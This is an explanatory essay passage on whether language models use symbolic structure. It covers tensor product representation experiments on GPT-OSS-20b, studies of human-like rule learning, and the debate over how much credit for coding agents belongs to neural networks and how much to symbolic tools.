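A network represents its input as vectors, or lists of numbers. Simply adding up a vector for each word would lose the order, and "cats chase dogs" would look the same as "dogs chase cats". A *tensor product representation* solves this by combining each item, or *filler*, with its position, or *role*. Suppose A is 1 and C is 3, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Multiplying each letter by its position and adding the results gives

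- CA: 3 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) = (3, 1)
- AC: 1 · (1, 0) + 3 · (0, 1) = (1, 3)

In a trained network, the numbers wouldn't look this tidy. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow the whole representation to be stretched, rotated and shifted:

*E* = *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the vectors for the fillers and roles, ⊗ is the tensor product, and *W* and *b* do the stretching, rotating and shifting. The test has four steps:

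1. Choose the roles, such as "subject" and "object".
2. Train the numbers in the formula so that its vectors match the network's as closely as possible.
3. Put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own.
4. Let the rest of the network run and check whether the answer is still right.

The researchers applied this to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the part of the input that varied between problems. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

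The researchers could also edit the symbols. While GPT-OSS worked on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". The model then gave the answer to −2 + 8 × −4, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, including moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is good evidence that the model uses the structure, because a mere correlation wouldn't let the researchers control its answers.

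The experiments don't show how the network builds these vectors or how it computes an answer from them. The researchers also chose the roles by hand. For code, a role might be "second letter in the list stored as *x*", so the researchers' own program had already worked out the structure of the input. The tasks were short and followed fixed patterns.

The structure is also only approximate, though an approximate symbol system can still work very well on average. In a separate test, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a complex sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop at its end. The decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the formula's. They conclude that the network contains a noisy version of the symbolic structure, which the formula cleans up.

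### Learning rules as people do

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) studied behaviour instead of internal vectors. Their task came from an earlier experiment in which people learned an invented word such as "wudsy" from examples. A wudsy object might be blue or small but not both, or it might be the only medium-sized object in its set.

The best existing models of how people infer rules have logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not" built in and use probability to choose among possible rules. Language models, which have no such operations built in, matched people's answers at least as well as those models did. They also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they probably weren't just reproducing the older models internally.

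This experiment measured similarity to people, who make mistakes. A language model can match human answers very closely without finding the exact rule, so the result doesn't conflict with the low holdout-exact scores on INDUCTION.

People can combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from a few examples, and researchers long took these abilities as evidence that the mind works with symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that this evidence is weaker if neural networks can do the same things without built-in symbols. Neural networks now do much the same. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

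Griffiths and colleagues still see an important role for symbols, because these networks learned from language, mathematics and code, which symbolic systems had produced. They also acknowledge that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can alter a language model's behaviour, which shouldn't happen if the model were applying a fixed rule.

### Who gets the credit for tools

Both sides can claim coding agents as a success, because a neural network writes the program and a symbolic interpreter runs it. Marcus says Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. Marra and colleagues also describe symbolic tools as central to today's leading models. A supporter of scaling can answer that Python interpreters are decades old, and that agents became useful only when the networks improved. Belle and Marcus themselves cite 2023 tests that give this reply some support.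 In those tests, language models with tools did poorly because they couldn't reliably translate problems into calculations or use the tools.

A simple calculation shows why the argument is hard to settle. Suppose a model writes the right program with probability *q* and correctly works out the program's result by itself with probability 0.5, while an interpreter always gets the result right.

| | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
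|---|---|---|
| Older model, *q* = 0.3 | 15% | 30% |
| Newer model, *q* = 0.9 | 45% | 90% |

The interpreter doubles either model's score, and the newer model triples the score with or without the interpreter. Going from 15% to 90% requires both, so the gain cannot be divided between them in a unique way.

A better test is to remove the tools and track performance as models improve. If a separate solver is unavoidable, each new generation of models without one should still fail on problems much longer than those in training. If networks can learn the symbolic procedure themselves, those failures should disappear. The two sides would first have to agree on whether a model may write down intermediate steps, since these are also explicit symbols. The ARC-AGI-3 results are ambiguous for this reason. GPT-6 Astra did well with only its own notes, but those notes included a symbolic model of each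 game.

Another test would be whether a network can handle combinations it has not seen in training. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. Their own formula could handle combinations left out of its training, but the network could have learned those combinations during its own training. They suggest that a network may develop symbolic structure only for combinations it has encountered. Researchers would have to leave the combinations out of the network's training too. If the network still handled them correctly, that would be strong evidence that it can apply its symbols as generally as an explicit rule does.

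The amount of training data may also separate the two views. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from roughly 10 million to 100 million words, while language models use trillions and do much worse when limited to a human amount. If people learn efficiently because they have built-in symbols, adding symbols to a network should help most when data are scarce. But Griffiths and colleagues also describe *meta-learning*, in which a network practises on many small learning problems until it can learn a new one from a few examples. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same number of words and account for the practice problems and the work of designing the symbols.
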